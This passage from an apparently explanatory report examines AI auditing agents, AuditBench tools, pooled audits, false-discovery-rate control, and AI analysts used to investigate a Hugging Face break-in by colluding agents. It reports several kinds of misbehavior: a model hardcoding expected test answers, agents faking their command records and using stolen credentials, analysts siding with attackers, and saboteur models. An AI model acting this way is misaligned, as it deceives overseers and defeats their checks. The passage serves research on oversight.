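Sheshadri and colleagues also checked what each tool's output revealed without an agent. Some tools produced good evidence but didn't help the agent, a mismatch they call the tool-to-agent gap.

Agents never tried plain text completion, a useful tool, in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When they had prefilling, they often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway, so the answers revealed little. The scaffolded versions helped because they made these choices for the agent.

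Tools also distracted agents with irrelevant or false evidence. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model chances to commit sabotage, which has little to do with most of the planted behaviors. Agents that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. With access to Petri, the number of runs that found excessive deference to users rose from 17 to 41 out of 64, but the number that found a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Honesty steering did more harm because it often made targets claim misalignment they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.

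*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri auditors different resources to consult while auditing coding agents, and found that what they elicited could depend on those resources. An overseer who compares two audits should therefore check that both auditors had the same resources.

In other runs, the agent had good evidence but drew the wrong hypothesis from it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more cheerful as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described its rising enthusiasm, but agents called it sycophancy. This looks like the preference for familiar explanations that the previous section described, although a stronger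 agent might have noticed the difference.

Stronger models seem to stay closer to their evidence. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), agents observed parts of a network and proposed what each part did. One of the paper's authors then judged whether each hypothesis followed from the agent's own observations. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each produced fully supported hypotheses for 16 of 17 parts (94.1%), while Qwen-3-Coder more often added details it had not observed. This check can detect only unsupported hypotheses, since a hypothesis can follow from the observations and still be false.

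The tools sometimes worked as intended. In models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, the agent found the skepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features about governance and regulation, and the agent then questioned the target about that topic until the bias appeared. With activation oracles, it found the bias in 14 of 16 runs.

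### Pooling many investigations

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested an agent on the auditing game described earlier, in which three of four human teams discovered that a model was trying to please reward models. Under realistic conditions, a single agent solved the game in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and having another agent combine their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

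Pooling runs makes a rare insight more likely, but something still has to recognize it. If each run independently had a 13% chance of success, ten runs would include at least one correct answer about 75% of the time ($1-0.87^{10}$), but the final answer could still be wrong even when one of the runs was right. The 42% may also be too high, because Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent.

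Anthropic also published full transcripts. In one investigation of about 780 turns, an agent found a good explanation and then moved away from it. At turn 30, the agent attributed the model's odd behavior to commercial bias because the model kept promoting products such as bottled water. By turn 132, the agent had searched the training data and proposed that the model had learned from fictional research about biases in AI training. This was close to the truth, since the developers had planted documents about errors in reward models.

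Much later, the agent noticed the same oddities in conversations about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting. It reasoned that research on AI training would never cover these subjects, and concluded with 95% confidence that the model had learned from coordinated fabrications in many fields. A much simpler explanation is that a model that has learned to add atomic numbers whenever it mentions a chemical element will also do so when it talks about beekeeping. The agent's final list of 139 behaviors included ordinary habits of language models, such as giving several examples when one would do. Its account of the root cause didn't mention any attempt to please reward models.

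An investigator that finds this many problems also needs testing on ordinary models. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) did this for a related task in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, which was to detect whether a customer had secretly removed a model's safeguards through a company's fine-tuning service. The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the customer's training data and question both the original and fine-tuned models before giving a risk score from 0 to 10. The test included eight malicious fine-tunes and five benign ones.

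The table shows the share of malicious cases the auditor caught when researchers set the threshold to allow a given rate of false alarms. In the pooled version, a main auditor received the conclusions of ten separate audits.

| False alarms allowed | One audit | Ten audits, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6% | 49.4% |
| 1% | 20.3% | 50.7% |
| 5% | 40.4% | 55.8% |

The improvement in the first row is large partly because one stray high score on a benign model raises the threshold for every other case. Pooling probably smooths out such scores. The auditor's overall ability to rank malicious models above benign ones improved much less, from 0.788 to 0.843 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Egler and colleagues had also considered that pooling might amplify poor reasoning, which seems most likely when all the audits make the same mistake.

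Even a low rate of false alarms matters when the thing an auditor is looking for is rare. With every tool available, a single audit caught 56.2% of malicious cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose that one fine-tuning job in 200 is malicious. The probability that a flagged job is malicious is then

$$\frac{0.005\times0.562}{0.005\times0.562+0.995\times0.01}\approx22\%$$

so nearly four in five alarms would be false. The 1% is also uncertain, because it comes from 100 audits of only five benign models. Some of the alarms were partly justified, since harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

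People and agents can do better together when the misbehavior is obvious. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an auditing agent on models that might have been trained to sabotage Anthropic. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behavior, and two benign models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate.

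### Planted and natural behaviors

Planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of what a model represents, while a natural tendency may be spread more widely. Planted behaviors also have a single documented cause, but a natural behavior may have several, as Kimi K2.5's warnings to investors did.

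In other ways, the planted cases are harder than real incidents. The target models were trained not to confess, and the AuditBench agent had to discover the odd behavior itself, whereas an operator who finds a deleted monitor already knows what needs explaining. Karvonen and colleagues found that language models can often guess the cause of an oddity once it is known. The agent could also report a real problem that the Llama model had before the planting, which the scoring would count as wrong.

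Planted cases leave out a further risk, which is that the pattern an investigator wants to explain may not exist. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, asked AI systems to find patterns in ordinary models. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Another was to find the circumstances in which an image generator favors cats of a certain color. The researchers then tested each reported pattern with 100 new queries. They measured the false discovery rate, defined as

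$$\text{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{false patterns reported}}{\max(\text{all patterns reported},\,1)}\right]$$

This error rate was about 0.4 or higher for every method that relied on a language model's judgment, including an investigator agent that kept a research log, as the AuditBench agent does. An investigator that errs this often will regularly look for the cause of behavior that doesn't happen.

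The remedy was to spend half the queries on finding patterns and the other half on testing them with new responses. Each test produces an e-value, which can be thought of as a gambler's winnings. Someone who starts with \$1 and bets against the claim that there is no pattern can't expect to make money if the claim is true, so a large sum is evidence of a pattern. If the agent tests $K$ patterns and the researchers will tolerate a false discovery rate of $\alpha$, they keep the top $k$ patterns, for the largest $k$ that satisfies

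$$\frac{k\,E^{[k]}}{K}\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

where $E^{[k]}$ is the $k$th largest e-value. With 20 patterns and $\alpha=0.1$, a single pattern needs an e-value of at least 200 to be accepted alone, but five can be accepted together if each reaches 40. The standard becomes stricter as the agent tries more ideas, which corrects for the fact that some will look good by luck.

This lowered the false discovery rate to roughly the 10% target, but it also produced 36% fewer true discoveries for the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues recovered some of those lost discoveries with a method that adapts to the number of patterns tested. They caution that a pattern may still depend on how the agent wrote its prompts. The test also can't explain why a pattern occurs, since passing it shows only that the pattern is real.

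### AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

Wijk and colleagues needed AI analysts to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but had no known correct answers to check the analysts' findings against. They had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often managed other agents. The analysis used about \$400,000 worth of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages.

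The human investigators tried to check the agents' work by hand, but message fragments made little sense out of context, and the agents' reports were long and hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators therefore largely had to defer to the agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

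Some errors involved behavior nobody had thought to ask about. A search of the transcripts for deception missed that agents had learned to fake the records of their own commands. The investigators discovered this in follow-up work during their third visit. They then ran a dedicated search, which found 96 cases but missed several others. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the team did not learn parts of the story it now considers central until almost the end.

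The analysis agents did better on narrow questions with checkable answers. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators took 100 random messages from the message board used by the agents under study and had an analysis agent look for the action that posted each one. It found the action for 93 messages and probably identified the sender of six more. Another agent helped write software that estimated when each action took place. The investigators tested the software by hiding about 139,000 known times, one by one, and its estimates had a median error of about 12 seconds.

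Judging conduct was harder. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacker used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had approval "from the board", which was the message board where the other attackers were planning the break-in. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compared this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers had approved the job.

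This bias is especially harmful when the analyst is investigating motives. An attacker's reasoning includes a justification for the attack, and an analyst that accepts it will tend to rank an innocent explanation too high. Wijk and colleagues worry that their report may be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception for this reason. They also think the analysts may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

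The investigators could not rule out that the analysts had deceived them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models under investigation, and 122 of the transcripts recorded copies of it taking part in the message board. Reading about agents that colluded might also have made the analysts think more about collusion. The investigators noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have detected one. Greenblatt added that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage, but he thinks this will probably not be true in future cases.

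Albergotti treated the investigation as a test of whether people can use AI to counter rogue AI, and concluded that it fell short. The investigators agree that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but they say that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. Whether AI analysts are worth using therefore depends on the alternative. A person can read the whole transcript when the incident is a single deleted monitor, but when it involves a thousand agents, overseers have to choose between flawed analysis and almost no analysis.

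### How wrong explanations affect human reviewers

To catch an AI investigator's mistakes, a human reviewer must disagree with it when it is wrong, and older research on automation suggests that this is difficult. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) cites studies from 1997 and 1999 in which operators accepted incorrect automated recommendations without looking for evidence against them. The paper also documents well-formed but wrong explanations of an AI agent's behavior. It assumes that these would mislead an operator, but says it did not test this.

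It is unclear how well the older findings transfer. Operators can often check a simple recommendation against an instrument reading, whereas incident reviewers get a long narrative from an AI investigator that also selected the evidence, which should make errors harder to notice. But incident reviewers usually have more time than operators, and they may start out suspicious. Arthur's results from the previous section suggest that reviewers may find a model's wrong explanations plausible even before they defer to it.

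An example with invented numbers shows why good average performance doesn't settle the matter. Suppose that reviewers working alone find the right explanation 60% of the time. With an AI suggestion, they are right 90% of the time when the suggestion is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. If the suggestion is right with probability $q$, their accuracy is

$$0.9q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.6q$$

which exceeds 60% only if $q$ is above one half. For familiar incidents, where the AI might be right 80% of the time, reviewers reach 78%. For unusual ones, where it might be right 20% of the time, they fall to 42%. If most incidents are familiar, the assistant improves the average while making reviewers worse at the unusual cases, which may well include the first serious case of misalignment.

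Researchers could directly test how AI reports affect investigators by using AuditBench models, whose planted behaviors are known. They could randomly assign investigators to receive a correct AI report, a confident but wrong one, or no report, then compare how many in each group find the planted behavior. The same study could test whether any safeguard reduces the damage from the wrong reports.

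### Safeguards for AI-assisted investigations

The best-supported check is to rerun the decisive experiments. Madras and colleagues showed that testing an AI system's findings on new responses removes most of the false findings. The responses need to be new because those that suggested an explanation will tend to fit it. In the case of the deleted monitor, a person could repeat, without the AI investigator's help, the one or two comparisons that its conclusion depends on, such as how often the model deletes a slow monitor compared with a fast one. This can confirm the measurements, but the person still has to judge whether they support the proposed motive.

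*ProbeAgent* (2026), a system for diagnosing why AI agents fail at tasks, also relies on new experiments. The same failure can have different causes, and explaining the failed transcript does not show which one was responsible. Investigators need access to the model to run these experiments, and Wijk and colleagues did not have access to the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

When nobody can rerun the model, investigators can at least record what the transcript supports before adding anything else. Each claim in the AI's report would point to a specific command, output or message, and a person would read a random sample of these passages with enough context to understand them. Claims about motive would go in a separate list. Checking the references would have exposed the approval "from the board" fairly quickly, because the reader would have seen which board it was. This method offers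 less protection against omissions, because a report can cite its passages correctly and still leave out the one that matters. The transcript itself may also be false if commands were spoofed.

Investigators could also have one AI analyst read only the agent's commands and outputs, and another read its reasoning as well. The main evidence for this approach is that Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions when it could not see the model's reasoning. Some of the extra flags may have been false alarms, but a large disagreement between the two analysts would show reviewers where the conclusion depends on the agent's own explanation of its actions.

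The case for using different models is weaker than it looks. Pooling helped in both Anthropic's auditing game and Egler and colleagues' study, but neither result came from mixing models. The second opinion on the malicious code change shows that another AI analyst can make an error worse. Using a different company's model would still have removed one concern about the Hugging Face analysis, that the model was reading transcripts of its own copies. But that model might also tend to sympathize with the agent it reads about, so investigators should first try it on a few transcripts where they already know what happened.

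Human investigators can also write down their own hypotheses before they see the AI's. The evidence for this is indirect. AuditBench agents that read Petri's summaries asked fewer questions of their own and often pursued Petri's ideas, and people may react similarly to a ready-made list. Writing the list takes perhaps half an hour and leaves a record of which ideas came from whom. If the operator's list for the deleted monitor includes a badly worded instruction and the AI's report doesn't, the operator knows to check the prompt before accepting the report.
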